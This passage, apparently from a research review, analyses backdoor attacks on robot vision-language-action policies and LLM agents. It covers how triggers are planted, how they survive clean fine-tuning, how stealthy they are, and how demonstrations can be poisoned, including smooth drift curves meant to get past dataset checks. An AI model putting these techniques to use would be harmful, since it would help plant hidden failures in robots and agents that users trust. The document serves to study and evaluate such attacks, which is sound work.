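| Modules trained by the attacker | Clean success | Triggered success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 96.4% | 95.4% | – |
| Stable modules only | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| All modules | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Sensitive modules only | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

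The stable modules contain nearly all of the model's parameters, so the first two attacks differ only in whether the attacker also trains two small networks. Freezing those networks raised the ASR from 42.2% to 95.3%. This is probably because the small networks, when trainable, learn part of the malicious behaviour, which the user's training then overwrites, whereas freezing them forces the stable modules to learn all of it.

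For the sensitive modules, even the ASR of 10.8% overstates the effect of the trigger, which lowered success by only 2.4 percentage points. On LIBERO-Object, the policy did slightly better with the trigger than without it, yet the ASR was 15.3% because the policy had become worse at the suite with or without the trigger.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this weak result to fine-tuning erasing the backdoor, but they compare only models that the user has already fine-tuned. The backdoor may never have worked well. Before the attack, a clean image and a triggered one have almost the same features, and two small networks may not be able to tell them apart. Testing the same models before clean fine-tuning would show which explanation is right.

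Another group's tests provide some evidence that the INFUSE backdoor survives fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues tested INFUSE policies in 500 episodes per suite, apparently after clean fine-tuning. The policies succeeded in 92.6% to 98.0% of episodes without the trigger, depending on the suite, and in no episodes with it.

### How far does stability depend on the fine-tuning recipe?

A module may change little during fine-tuning because the user's task gives it little to learn, or because the user's training method barely updates it. In the second case, a user with a different training method could change it much more.

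With OpenVLA-OFT, users commonly train a LoRA adapter on the large vision-language modules but train the small action head in full. This alone could make the large modules look stable. Common optimisers adjust each parameter's step so that its size depends mostly on the learning rate, so a thousandfold difference in how far modules move would be more surprising if users trained every parameter directly at the same learning rate. Even then, parameters whose gradients often change sign would move less overall.

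Whether a backdoor survives can depend on which layers users train. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an older attack on image models that planted a backdoor in layers the attacker expected users to freeze. Its ASR fell from 99% to 0% when users trained every layer. INFUSE makes a weaker assumption, because it only needs the stable modules to change little. Still, Zhou and colleagues' claim that it survives arbitrary fine-tuning goes beyond their experiments, which cover a limited set of tasks and training methods.

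Planting a backdoor in a stable module does not guarantee that it survives fine-tuning either. *BadVLA* plants its backdoor in OpenVLA's projector, which Zhou and colleagues rank among the stable modules, yet the attack was much weaker after they fine-tuned the model on clean data. This is possibly because *BadVLA* relies on the later layers to respond badly to unfamiliar features, and retraining the action head may change that response. INFUSE instead trains the stable modules directly on malicious actions. The three measures of change do little to explain this difference, because Zhou and colleagues apply them to ordinary fine-tuning and not to the policy's response to a trigger.

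Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for the white-box version of *ATAAT*, which plants its backdoor in neurons that are almost inactive on clean tasks. They expect later clean training to change those neurons little because it mainly updates active ones. This is plausible if the user's tasks resemble the attacker's, but a new task may activate neurons that the attacker's tasks did not use. Chen and colleagues support the claim by reasoning about how training works, without a fine-tuning experiment.

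Attackers can also train directly for persistence. Jin and colleagues did this for vision encoders, and Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did it for software-engineering agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Both groups' backdoors survived clean fine-tuning better than the backdoors used for comparison.

### Results on other policies and a physical arm

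Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison on two more policies and on the Franka arm running OpenVLA-OFT. In the simulated tests with SpatialVLA, the user's data came from Bridge, a dataset of real demonstrations on a WidowX arm. The table gives averages after clean fine-tuning.

| Test | Unmodified: clean / triggered | *BadVLA*: clean / triggered | *BadVLA* ASR | INFUSE: clean / triggered | INFUSE ASR |
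|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% / 95.4% | 87.1% / 62.2% | 31.7% | 95.0% / 3.1% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% / 96.3% | 88.5% / 48.6% | 45.2% | 90.7% / 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% / 42.6% | 41.3% / 21.9% | 39.4% | 40.8% / 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Franka arm | 29.3% / 29.0% | 28.0% / 19.0% | 36.6% | 28.3% / 5.3% | 79.8% |

INFUSE was less consistent on π0.5 than on OpenVLA. The policy completed no triggered tasks on LIBERO-Object but completed 20.6% of those on LIBERO-Spatial. The older attack varied even more. Its attack success rate on π0.5 was 29.1% on LIBERO-Object and 72.5% on LIBERO-Goal, so the task can greatly affect how much of a backdoor survives.

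With SpatialVLA, the most informative test was putting an eggplant in a basket. The unmodified policy succeeded every time on this task but less than 30% of the time on the other three, where the trigger had less room to lower the success rate. After clean fine-tuning, the INFUSE policy succeeded at the eggplant task 96% of the time without the trigger and 0% with it, while the BadVLA policy succeeded 100% of the time without the trigger and 44% with it.

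The physical results are weaker because the arm was not very good at its tasks. Besides knocking an object over, it had to cover an object with a towel, which an unmodified policy did successfully 24% of the time, and put an object in a box, which it did 18% of the time. The INFUSE policy was about as good without the trigger, but with the trigger its success rates fell to 6% and 2%.

Averaged over all three tasks, the trigger reduced the INFUSE policy's success rate from 28.3% to 5.3%. The ASR of 79.8% expresses this as a relative loss, not as the share of trials in which the robot carried out the attacker's action. Such a figure is easy to misread when the baseline is this low. The experiment does show that a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning and affect a real arm.

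None of these tests measured whether the robot still performed the malicious action trained into it using INFUSE. In the trajectories that Zhou and colleagues plotted, clean fine-tuning partly corrected the triggered motion, but the motion was still visibly different from normal. This partial correction could spoil an attack that depends on a specific movement, though it may not matter to an attacker who only wants the robot to fail.

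### What happens with more clean training?

Tests at several points during clean fine-tuning show how quickly a backdoor weakens. An and colleagues ran such a test on *FlowHijack* by continuing to train the backdoored π0 on clean data with LoRA. They apparently used the pose-locking attack with an upside-down cup as the trigger. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on their targeted backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT, counting an attack as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's whole task.

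| Clean training steps | *FlowHijack* ASR, LIBERO-Goal | *FlowHijack* ASR, LIBERO-Spatial | *Sparse Poison* targeted success, LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 72.8% | 77.4% |
| 3,000 | 86.7% | 64.7% | – |
| 5,000 | 69.8% | 58.2% | 73.4% |
| 10,000 | 67.7% | 55.6% | – |

The *FlowHijack* ASR counts a few failures that would have happened without the trigger, but only a few, because the policy's clean success stayed between 94% and 96%. The trigger therefore caused most of the failures that remained after 10,000 steps.

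The first 1,000 fine-tuning steps had almost no effect on the attack success rate (ASR) in *FlowHijack*. The ASR then fell quickly until step 5,000, but the next 5,000 steps lowered it by only two to three more percentage points. Users therefore can't rely on brief fine-tuning to remove the backdoor, or assume that twice as much training will remove twice as much of it.

An and colleagues suggest that the backdoor occupies specific directions in the weights that clean training hardly changes. Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that the policy could already do the clean tasks when this training began, so it had little left to learn and its clean gradient was probably small. The user in this test seems to have trained on the same tasks as the attacker, unlike the users in the *BadVLA* and INFUSE experiments. Learning a new task would change the parameters more and might damage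 the backdoor further.

The targeted backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT weakened in a different way. In the first 1,000 steps, targeted success fell by 9 percentage points while clean success hardly changed, from 95.2% to 94.6%, so fine-tuning seems to have damaged the backdoor itself. Over the next 4,000 steps, targeted success fell by another 4 points and clean success by 4.4, so the later loss may only mean that the robot was getting worse at handling objects in general.

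Huang and colleagues suggest that their backdoor persists partly because they merge its LoRA adapter into the policy's main weights, which leaves no separate adapter for a user to remove. Merging plausibly makes the backdoor harder to delete, but it does not explain why further training of those weights had so little effect.

### Four outcomes in language-model agents

Later training may also change a backdoor rather than just weaken it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an 8-billion-parameter language model that uses software tools. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the malicious actions included deleting files and transferring money.

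This defense differs from the clean fine-tuning that a robot's owner would normally do. The defender does not know the original backdoor, so they first train a second one into the model, with a known trigger and action. They then train the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears, hoping that this will also remove the original backdoor.

After the first step alone, the 115 experiments had four kinds of outcome:

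- **Erasure (about 56%).** The original trigger no longer had a meaningful effect.
- **Rerouting (about 19%).** The original trigger now caused the action of the second backdoor. For example, a location that used to make the agent delete files might now make it transfer money.
- **Persistence (about 15%).** The original trigger still caused the original action in more than 15% of trials.
- **Partial survival (about 10%).** The original action still occurred, but in only 5% to 15% of trials.

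The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. In those cases the first step either erased or rerouted it. This is probably because the agent had learned to write the same phrase whenever it recognised a trigger of that type, and the second backdoor attached a new action to that phrase.

The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 tests, the original trigger then caused the original action less than 5% of the time. But an analysis of one model's internal activity found traces of the original trigger after the agent had returned to normal behaviour, so the model may still detect a trigger that it no longer acts on.

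Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Robot policies can hold several backdoors too, as *TrapVLA* showed with its four configured failures.

These percentages come from one model and an unusual training procedure, so they are not estimates for robots. But most of the robot experiments could not have detected rerouting, because they recorded only whether the original task failed. Measuring what the robot does when the trigger appears, before and after clean fine-tuning, would distinguish a backdoor that survived intact from one that changed.

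## How much clean-task performance does a hidden backdoor cost?

In most published comparisons, a backdoored policy's success rate on clean tasks is within three percentage points of an unmodified policy's, and some of the tests are too small to distinguish a loss of that size from chance. A few attacks lower the success rate much more, and the usual tests would not detect some kinds of damage.

### Four meanings of stealth

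Papers call a backdoor stealthy for four different reasons:

- **Normal success.** The robot completes its ordinary tasks when no trigger is present.
- **An inconspicuous trigger.** A person who sees the trigger has no reason to suspect it.
- **Plausible motion.** Once triggered, the robot moves as it would during normal work or an ordinary mistake.
- **Selectivity.** Similar but harmless inputs do not activate the backdoor.

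An attack can do well on one measure of clean-task performance and badly on another. For example, if any mug activates the backdoor, the robot will still pass tests in scenes without mugs but fail in most kitchens, because they contain mugs.

The table shows what the main studies measured. It includes one attack that involves no fine-tuning, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), because it provides the best data on selectivity. This attack planted a backdoor by flipping 68 bits in the stored parameters of a finished policy.

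| Study | Normal success | Plausible motion | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Yes | Plotted paths only | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Plotted paths only | No |
| An and colleagues | Yes | Hand speed in one task, final hand position | Upright and fallen cups |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, without an unmodified policy for comparison | No | No |
| Zhan and colleagues (planners) | Yes | No | Scenes without the trigger object |
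| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | Look-alikes and unrelated objects |

The table has no column for inconspicuous triggers because none of these studies reports asking people whether they noticed the trigger. *BadVLA* formally defines its trigger as a change to the image below a perceptual limit, but the triggers it tested were all plainly visible. People would more plausibly overlook an upside-down cup, as used in *FlowHijack*. The trigger in Li and colleagues' main attack includes the word "magic" between asterisks, which anyone reading the instruction would probably notice.

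### What the composite score measures

*BadVLA* uses the composite attack success rate (ASR) defined earlier, as do Zhou and colleagues. It multiplies two fractions, both measured relative to the unmodified policy. The first is how much of the success rate with the trigger present the backdoor eliminates, and the second is how much of the success rate without the trigger the policy keeps.

In *BadVLA*'s main test on LIBERO-10, with the pixel block as the trigger, the unmodified policy succeeded 96.7% of the time with or without the trigger. The backdoored policy succeeded 95.0% of the time without it and never with it:

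$$\left(1-\frac{0}{96.7}\right)\times\frac{95.0}{96.7}=98.2\%$$

The trigger worked every time. The attack success rate (ASR) is 1.8 percentage points short of 100% only because the backdoored policy's clean success rate is lower than the unmodified policy's. Elsewhere the paper reports the unmodified policy's clean success on this suite as 95.0%, and using that figure raises the ASR for the same backdoored result to 100%.

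In Zhou and colleagues' "Pick into Box" task on the Franka arm, both policies succeeded 18% of the time without the trigger. With the trigger, the unmodified policy still succeeded 18% of the time and the backdoored one 2%:

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{18}\right)\times\frac{18}{18}=88.9\%$$

The attack was highly effective in relative terms, cutting the arm's success rate from 18% to 2%. The drop was only 16 percentage points because the arm already failed most of its attempts without the attack.

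Other papers use metrics that would give the same trials different scores. An and colleagues count the share of triggered tasks that fail. *SABER* (2026), which attacks unmodified policies by editing text, subtracts the success rate under attack from the normal success rate.

| Measure | *BadVLA*, LIBERO-10 | Zhou and colleagues, "Pick into Box" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of triggered trials that fail | 100% | 98% |
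| Composite ASR | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Drop in the backdoored policy's success | 95 points | 16 points |

The three measures give nearly the same result when the policy is good at its task, but they diverge when it is poor. An attack success rate (ASR) from a weak policy therefore means little without the success rates used to calculate it.

The composite score can also make it unclear which part of an attack failed. In *BadVLA*'s ablation, a damaged policy lowered the score even though the trigger still worked. Good performance on clean tasks can also raise the score. With the red mug on LIBERO-Object, the unmodified policy completed 95% of triggered tasks and the backdoored policy completed 5%, so the backdoor eliminated 94.7% of successes. The published ASR is higher, at 96.4%, because the backdoored policy happened to do slightly better than the unmodified one on clean tasks.

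None of these measures shows that the robot did what the attacker intended. On LIBERO-10, Li and colleagues' backdoored OpenVLA carried out the attacker's whole sequence in only 19.2% of triggered trials. Counting failures could have hidden this weakness.

### How small a loss could the tests detect?

*BadVLA* does not state the number of trials, even in its appendix, so the figure of 60 per suite, or six for each of a suite's ten tasks, is an inference from its success rates. One of those rates, 92.5% in a test with compressed images, is not possible with 60 trials, so the number of trials may have varied.

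If a policy succeeds in 57 of 60 trials, its measured success rate is 95%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%, so the policy's true failure rate could be anywhere from about one in fifty to one in seven.

Detecting a difference between two policies is harder still. Suppose the unmodified policy succeeds in 58 of 60 trials. The backdoored policy would have to fail at least ten of its 60 trials, a success rate of 83% or lower, for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Even if the backdoor reduced the true success rate from 96.7% to 83.3%, an experiment of this size would detect the loss only about 60% of the time.

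Pooled across four suites of 60 trials each, the average success rates in *BadVLA*'s ablation correspond to 232 successes in 240 trials for the unmodified policy and 230 for the backdoored one. The backdoored policy's success rate is 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from about 4 points lower to about 3 points higher.

The same sample is large enough to show that the trigger works. If a policy succeeds in none of 60 triggered trials, its true success rate is probably below 6%, far below any plausible clean success rate. *BadVLA* therefore provides much stronger evidence that the trigger works than that the backdoor leaves clean-task performance unchanged. However, the larger rerun by Fu and colleagues makes a big drop in clean-task performance unlikely.

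LIBERO evaluations usually run 50 trials per task, or 500 per suite. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) calls 50 per task the standard setting, and *NF-VLA* (2026), which introduces a new type of policy, also uses it. With 475 successes in 500 trials, the interval narrows to about 93% to 97%, and a difference of about three points between two policies becomes detectable.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang and colleagues ran 500 trials per condition and started the clean and triggered trials from the same 50 initial states for each task, so neither condition had easier starting positions. Comparing a backdoored policy with an unmodified one in the same way would give a more precise estimate of how much the backdoor reduces clean-task performance.

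A suite average can hide damage to a single task, even in a large test. If a backdoor halved a policy's success on one task out of ten, the average would drop by only about five points. Failures tend to cluster in a few tasks. The policy in *NF-VLA* failed 33 of 2,000 trials, and 11 of those failures came from two tasks involving drawers. The household planners of Al Nahian and colleagues also showed large swings on single tasks while their average stayed stable.

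### Clean performance across studies

The table compares clean-task success rates with and without a backdoor. The rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites, except for Chen and colleagues' rates, which cover only LIBERO-Spatial. The last column gives the smallest and largest changes on individual suites. The studies used different policies, triggers and training, so the table does not rank the attacks.

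| Attack | Policy | Unmodified | Backdoored | Change in points | Range across suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, pixel block | OpenVLA | 97.1% | 95.9% | −1.2 | −3.3 to +1.7 |
| *BadVLA*, red mug | OpenVLA | 97.5% | 96.7% | −0.8 | −3.3 to +1.7 |
| *BadVLA*, red stick | OpenVLA | 96.7% | 95.0% | −1.7 | −5.0 to +3.3 |
| INFUSE, after clean fine-tuning | OpenVLA | 96.4% | 95.0% | −1.4 | −2.9 to −0.1 |
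| INFUSE, after clean fine-tuning | π0.5 | 96.8% | 90.7% | −6.1 | −8.6 to −3.2 |
| *FlowHijack*, pose locking, object state | π0 | 94.2% | 92.5% | −1.7 | −3.0 to −0.8 |
| *FlowHijack*, offset, object state | π0 | 94.2% | 93.9% | −0.3 | −2.4 to +2.0 |
| *ATAAT*, added perturbation | OpenVLA | 91.5% | 88.8% | −2.7 | – |
| *ATAAT*, dormant neurons | OpenVLA | 91.5% | 78.1% | −13.4 | – |

Some suites show gains, but a backdoor is unlikely to make a robot more skilful. Chance or extra training could explain many of these gains. The second stage of *BadVLA* trains the policy further on clean demonstrations, which might improve its skill and offset some of the damage from the backdoor. A fairer comparison would give the unmodified policy the same additional training.

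INFUSE lowered π0.5's clean success rate on LIBERO-Goal from 98.0% to 89.4%, so the robot failed about five times as often. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe clean success as stable. A user without a clean version for comparison might still be satisfied with a policy that succeeds about nine times out of ten.

A backdoor can reduce clean success on long tasks more than the averages suggest. When An and colleagues adapted the *BadVLA* attack to π0, clean success on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 fell from 85.2% to between 69.6% and 74.7%, depending on the trigger. On the other three suites, it stayed within three points of the unmodified policy's rate. *FlowHijack* also reduced clean success most on LIBERO-10, by up to 6.1 points with a background trigger. Testing only short tasks could therefore miss much of the damage.

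The table leaves out Li and colleagues because their main results include no unmodified policy for comparison. With a combined text and object trigger, average clean success was 87.6% on OpenVLA, 75.5% on π0-fast and 61.0% on SpatialVLA. SpatialVLA completed only 19% of LIBERO-10 tasks, and we can't tell how much the backdoor contributed to that low rate. If attack success were measured by counting failures, this policy would score 81% even if the trigger had no effect.

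In trials on a physical Franka arm, the backdoored π0-fast completed 60% of its clean tasks and carried out the attacker's sequence in 50% of triggered trials. The unmodified policy's success rate is missing here too, so we can't tell how much, if at all, the backdoor reduced clean-task performance.

### What can a clean test miss?

The *BadVLA* policies scored zero on suites they had not been trained on, but they might have done so even without the backdoor, because each had been fine-tuned on a single suite before the attack. *BadVLA* does not report how the unmodified policies perform on those suites, so the zeros are not evidence that the backdoor destroyed a general ability. Running the four starting policies on the other suites would show whether it did.

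A backdoor might also make a policy worse at learning new tasks. After further fine-tuning on a new suite, the *BadVLA* policies had an average clean success rate of 90.7%, about six points below the unmodified policies for those suites. This comparison also lacks a control, and fine-tuning an unmodified policy from one suite on another might cause a similar loss.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is more informative, because they fine-tuned both clean and backdoored base checkpoints on the user's tasks. The clean checkpoint reached 95.5% on LIBERO-Goal, while the *BadVLA* checkpoint reached 75.5%. Averaged over the four suites, the backdoored policy was nine points worse on OpenVLA and eight points worse on π0.5. Zhou and colleagues may not have tuned their version of *BadVLA*, a competing attack, as carefully as the original, but the result suggests that a backdoor that barely affects measured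 performance at release can reduce it considerably when users adapt the model.

Clean tests also usually use familiar conditions. LIBERO-Plus, which *NF-VLA* used alongside the standard suites, contains 10,030 task variants with changes to the camera position, lighting, instructions, object layout and other conditions. A backdoored policy could match an unmodified one on the standard tasks and still do worse on these.

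*BadVLA* contains a small hint that a backdoor makes a policy more sensitive to image noise. Under the strongest noise tested, the backdoored policy's average clean success fell from about 96% to 91.3%, and on LIBERO-Object from 96.7% to 86.7%. But noise might harm an unmodified policy just as much, and the paper doesn't report how one performs under the same noise.

Success rates also don't measure how well the robot performs a task. In Huang and colleagues' tests of π0 and π0.5, a trial could last up to 220 control steps on LIBERO-Spatial and 520 on the long tasks. An arm that hesitated, took a longer route or bumped into something would still succeed if it finished in time. *SABER* tracks extra actions and constraint violations when a policy is under attack. Researchers could use the same measures on clean runs to test whether a backdoor makes the robot slower or less safe.

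### Why tests need harmless objects

Zhao and colleagues measured how much an added object disrupts a policy without a backdoor. They tested an unmodified and a backdoored policy with no added object, with harmless objects and with the trigger. These are the success rates for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-10:

| Scene | Unmodified policy | Backdoored policy |
|---|---|---|
| No added object | 95.0% | 94.5% |
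| Harmless objects | 77.0% | 71.0% |
| Trigger object | 75.5% | 2.0% |

Harmless objects reduced the backdoored policy's success by 23.5 points, but they also reduced the unmodified policy's success by 18 points, so only about six points of the drop could be due to the backdoor. Someone who tested only the backdoored policy might conclude that the backdoor often activated by mistake.

The effect of adding harmless objects depends on the tasks, so a control run on one task suite can't be used for another. On LIBERO-Spatial, the objects made no noticeable difference to the unmodified policy, which completed 97.6% of tasks without them and 97.9% with them.

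Zhao and colleagues summarise selectivity as a gap between two relative losses. Let $T$ be the success rate with the trigger and $H$ the success rate with harmless objects, with the subscripts $b$ and 0 for the backdoored and unmodified policies. The selectivity gap is

$$\text{SG} = \frac{T_0-T_b}{T_0} - \frac{H_0-H_b}{H_0}$$

On LIBERO-10, the backdoor eliminated 97.4% of successes in scenes with the trigger and 7.8% in scenes with harmless objects, a gap of 89.6 points. A backdoor that responded equally to every added object would have a gap near zero, but its composite ASR could still be close to 100%.

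Zhou and colleagues tested the unmodified policy with the trigger object, as did *BadVLA*, but neither reported how the backdoored policy behaves around other objects. In *FlowHijack*, An and colleagues reported results with upright and fallen cups only for the backdoored policy. Testing an unmodified policy with the same cups would help show whether the few additional failures came from the backdoor or from the clutter.

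Objects that look like the trigger are a harder test than unrelated objects. Zhao and colleagues used a red mug as the trigger on LIBERO-Spatial. When the red mug was present, the backdoored policy succeeded in less than 2% of trials across the angles and poses in their colour test. Success stayed above 92% with green, blue, yellow or cyan mugs, but ranged from 65% to 83% with orange mugs, which suggests that a similar colour sometimes activated the backdoor.

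The backdoor also depended on the object's shape. With red objects of other shapes, the policy succeeded in 81% to 100% of trials. With a blue mug next to a red box or capsule, it succeeded in about 95%, so a mug and a separate red object in the same scene were not enough to activate the backdoor.

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning may be less selective than this bit-flip backdoor. Zhao and colleagues chose their bit flips partly to suppress responses to harmless objects, whereas the objectives of *BadVLA* and INFUSE have no term for similar objects. Zhan and colleagues showed that planners needed explicit training to avoid false activations.

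## Why do the attacks assume control of training, and is it necessary?

Most of the attacks described so far assume the attacker has white-box training access. The attacker trains a model on their own computers and then delivers or publishes it, and the user installs it willingly, so the attacker never has to enter the user's network or touch the robot.

### What the attacker controls

In research on adversarial patches, a "white-box" attacker can read the victim model's parameters and gradients but cannot change the model. In *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses this access to design a printed pattern, such as a tablecloth. The attacker in *BadVLA* instead changes the model during training and has no influence over the robot afterward.

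Papers also use "black-box" inconsistently. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls the GoBA attack black-box because the attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters while the robot is running, but the *BadVLA* attacker doesn't need it then either. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more strictly, for an attacker who can change a small part of the training data but cannot see the parameters, gradients or training code.

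An attacker who controls training can use a loss that no set of demonstrations could reproduce. The separation term in *BadVLA*, for example, pushes the features of clean and triggered images apart without specifying any action. The attacker can also freeze modules, as Zhou and colleagues did in *INFUSE* to keep the backdoor out of the parts that change most when users fine-tune. With access to internal features, the attacker can check whether the model has learned to distinguish the trigger, without running a robot.

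Testing before release may matter just as much. An attacker who has the finished model can run it with and without the trigger, discard the versions that fail and publish one that works. Some data-only attacks succeed in one training run and fail in the next, and an attacker who never sees the finished model can't tell whether the attack worked.

The four main white-box attacks use this control in different ways:

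| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Use of control over training | What the user does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | A policy trained for a customer | Separates features, then freezes the perception module | May run it unchanged |
| *FlowHijack* | A fine-tuned policy for download | Adds loss terms that redirect the velocity field | Adopts it for its good performance |
| INFUSE | A base checkpoint | Trains the backdoor only into stable modules | Fine-tunes it on clean data |
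| BEAT | A fine-tuned planner | Compares the planner with a frozen earlier copy | Gives it household tasks |

### Is this much access realistic?

Zhou and colleagues object that the *BadVLA* attacker needs influence over the user's own fine-tuning, because the backdoor otherwise fades when the user trains the model further. The objection doesn't apply to a customer who buys a finished policy and runs it unchanged, since no later training follows the attacker's. For users who do train the model further, the strength of the objection depends on the fine-tuning, because the two groups that tested this attack got opposite results.

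*BadVLA* defends its assumption that the attacker controls training by noting that developers publish the weights of models such as OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which others often fine-tune. It also cites outsourced training, where customers can see little of what the training company does.

Open weights give the attacker a good model to modify, but the attacker still has to get the modified copy onto someone's robot. They can do this by training a model for a client who outsources the work, or by uploading the copy to a public model hub, where people may choose to download it. Neither route requires unusual technical access, but both require the victim to trust the supplier.

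Researchers planted every backdoor described here for their own experiments, so the results show that a malicious publisher could release such a checkpoint, but not that anyone has. Finding few known cases would not be very reassuring, because triggered failures are easy to overlook.

### The failed poisoning baselines

*BadVLA* gives three reasons to expect that data poisoning alone won't work on robots. A task can take hundreds of steps, so a small disturbance may fade before it matters. The policy combines images and language closely, so changing only one may not be enough to control the robot's movement. Good poisoned demonstrations are also hard to produce.

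The paper supports this with two simpler attacks on the same policies. The "data-poisoned" baseline used ordinary training on a mix of clean data and images with a trigger added, which were paired with random actions. The "model-poisoned" baseline changed the loss to push each number in a triggered action towards its largest or smallest value, whichever was further from the correct one. It gave this goal the same weight as the clean loss. Both attacks produced policies that completed no tasks in any of the four LIBERO suites, with or without the trigger.

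This does not show that an attacker has to control training, because the attacker also controlled training in the model-poisoned baseline, which failed just as completely. Both baselines used actions that made little sense as robot behaviour, and this is a more likely cause of failure than a lack of control over training.

Suppose every triggered example has a new random action $a^*$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the policy outputs $f$, its average squared error is

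$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-a^*)^2\big]=(f-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

Always outputting the mean reduces the first term to zero but leaves the second unchanged. If the actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best output is 0 and the error never falls below about 0.33. The random examples keep disturbing the shared parameters however long training lasts. If the attacker instead reverses the correct action each time, the policy can learn that rule and the error can fall to zero.

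*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference directly. The researchers poisoned demonstrations of five tasks on a low-cost physical arm and trained SmolVLA, a small policy, with either random or reversed actions. The table gives averages over the tasks, and attack success here is the share of triggered trials in which the task failed.

| Actions in the poisoned demonstrations | Clean success | Attack success |
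|---|---|---|
| No poisoned demonstrations | 91.3% | – |
| Random | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| Reversed | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Reversed actions worked better for the attacker on both measures. The gap in attack success understates the difference, because the policy trained on random actions already failed about a quarter of its tasks without the trigger.

Random actions lowered this policy's clean success by 16 percentage points but did not reduce it to zero, and in theory they shouldn't. Even if a policy that produces action tokens cannot detect the trigger and 10% of its examples have random actions, the correct token still appears in at least 90% of the examples for a given scene, so it remains the most likely output. The total collapse in *BadVLA* therefore probably had another cause, such as a much larger share of poisoned data or unstable training. A collapse is easier to explain for the model-poisoned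 baseline, because a policy that could not distinguish the trigger would be pushed towards extreme movements just as strongly in ordinary scenes as in triggered ones.

### Attacks that only add demonstrations

Several groups have since planted backdoors by changing demonstrations without altering the training procedure. In the table, the third row comes from a physical arm and the other four come from simulation.

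| Attack | Poisoned share | Trigger | Clean success (unmodified) | What the trigger achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropVLA | 0.31% | Red dot in the image | 99.2% of the unmodified rate | Gripper opened at once in 98.7% of trials |
| SilentDrift | 2% | Red dot in the image | 95.3% (96.6%) | Success fell by 93.2% in relative terms |
| State Backdoor | 10% | Starting joint position | 89.1% (90.6%) | About 94% of tasks failed |
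| BackdoorVLA | 4% | Object and phrase | 74.7% (not given) | Whole action sequence in 58.4% of trials |
| GoBA, as rerun by Huang and colleagues | 1% | Object | 82.4% (91.2%) | Attacker's task completed in 13.0% of trials |

The attacks differ mainly in how much new behaviour the poisoned demonstrations have to teach. Xu, Li and colleagues, whose attack was first called TabVLA, changed the least. They added a red dot to the camera images while the robot was holding an object and switched the gripper's command from closed to open. They left the other six numbers in each action as recorded. They changed the command for as many consecutive steps as one action chunk contains, so that overlapping chunks in the training data would not give the policy conflicting instructions.

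They then fine-tuned OpenVLA in the ordinary way. The training set had 432 demonstrations, so a poisoned share of 0.31% is only one or two demonstrations. That was enough to make the gripper open within 0.05 seconds of the dot appearing in nearly every trial. On a different LIBERO suite, without further training, the gripper still opened in 96% of the 134 trials that reached the right moment.

Such small numbers worked only with a visual trigger. With the word "carefully" as the trigger, the attack succeeded every time at 5% poisoning, but its average success rate fell to 67% at 1.25% and 31% at 0.31%. Each average comes from three training runs, and the results varied so much that the backdoor must have worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others.

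When Li and colleagues repeated the attack on three policies at 4% poisoning, the text trigger succeeded in 95% of trials on average, compared with 88% for the dot. This suggests that text triggers are not inherently weaker, though they may need a few more examples.

### Drifting and reversed movements

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) changed the arm's path instead of the gripper. It added a gradual drift to one real demonstration of each task as the hand approached the object, and a red dot to the images. The attack worked about equally well on π0 and on VLA-Adapter, a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters.

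Halving the poisoned share to 1% left some tasks with no poisoned demonstration and made the attack much weaker. The drift apparently did not carry over well from one task to another. This contrasts with DropVLA, perhaps because the command to open the gripper is the same in every task, while the approach to an object varies.

A data-only attacker also has to get the demonstrations past anyone who checks the dataset. *SilentDrift* tries to hide the drift by adding a multiple of this curve to the recorded actions:

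$$S(s)=6s^5-15s^4+10s^3$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 to 1 over the drift. The curve also rises from 0 to 1, with zero slope and curvature at both ends, so the drift starts gradually. An abrupt, constant offset caused about as many failures as the gradual drift, so the smoothness serves only to hide the attack.

The end of the added motion may be less well hidden. The recorded actions are displacements, so the added motion is fastest at $s=1$, and it stops suddenly if the demonstration continues after that point. As the formula stands, a check for abrupt changes in speed could still find it there.

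Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting joint position as the trigger and reversed the actions in the poisoned demonstrations. Reversing an action is a large change, but the same rule applies in every task, and a policy that has learned the correct movement has already learned most of what it needs to produce the opposite one. Their attacker does not know which policy the user will train, so the attacker chooses the trigger position using a substitute model. This hardly mattered in their tests, where positions chosen with one policy worked about 90% of the time on others.

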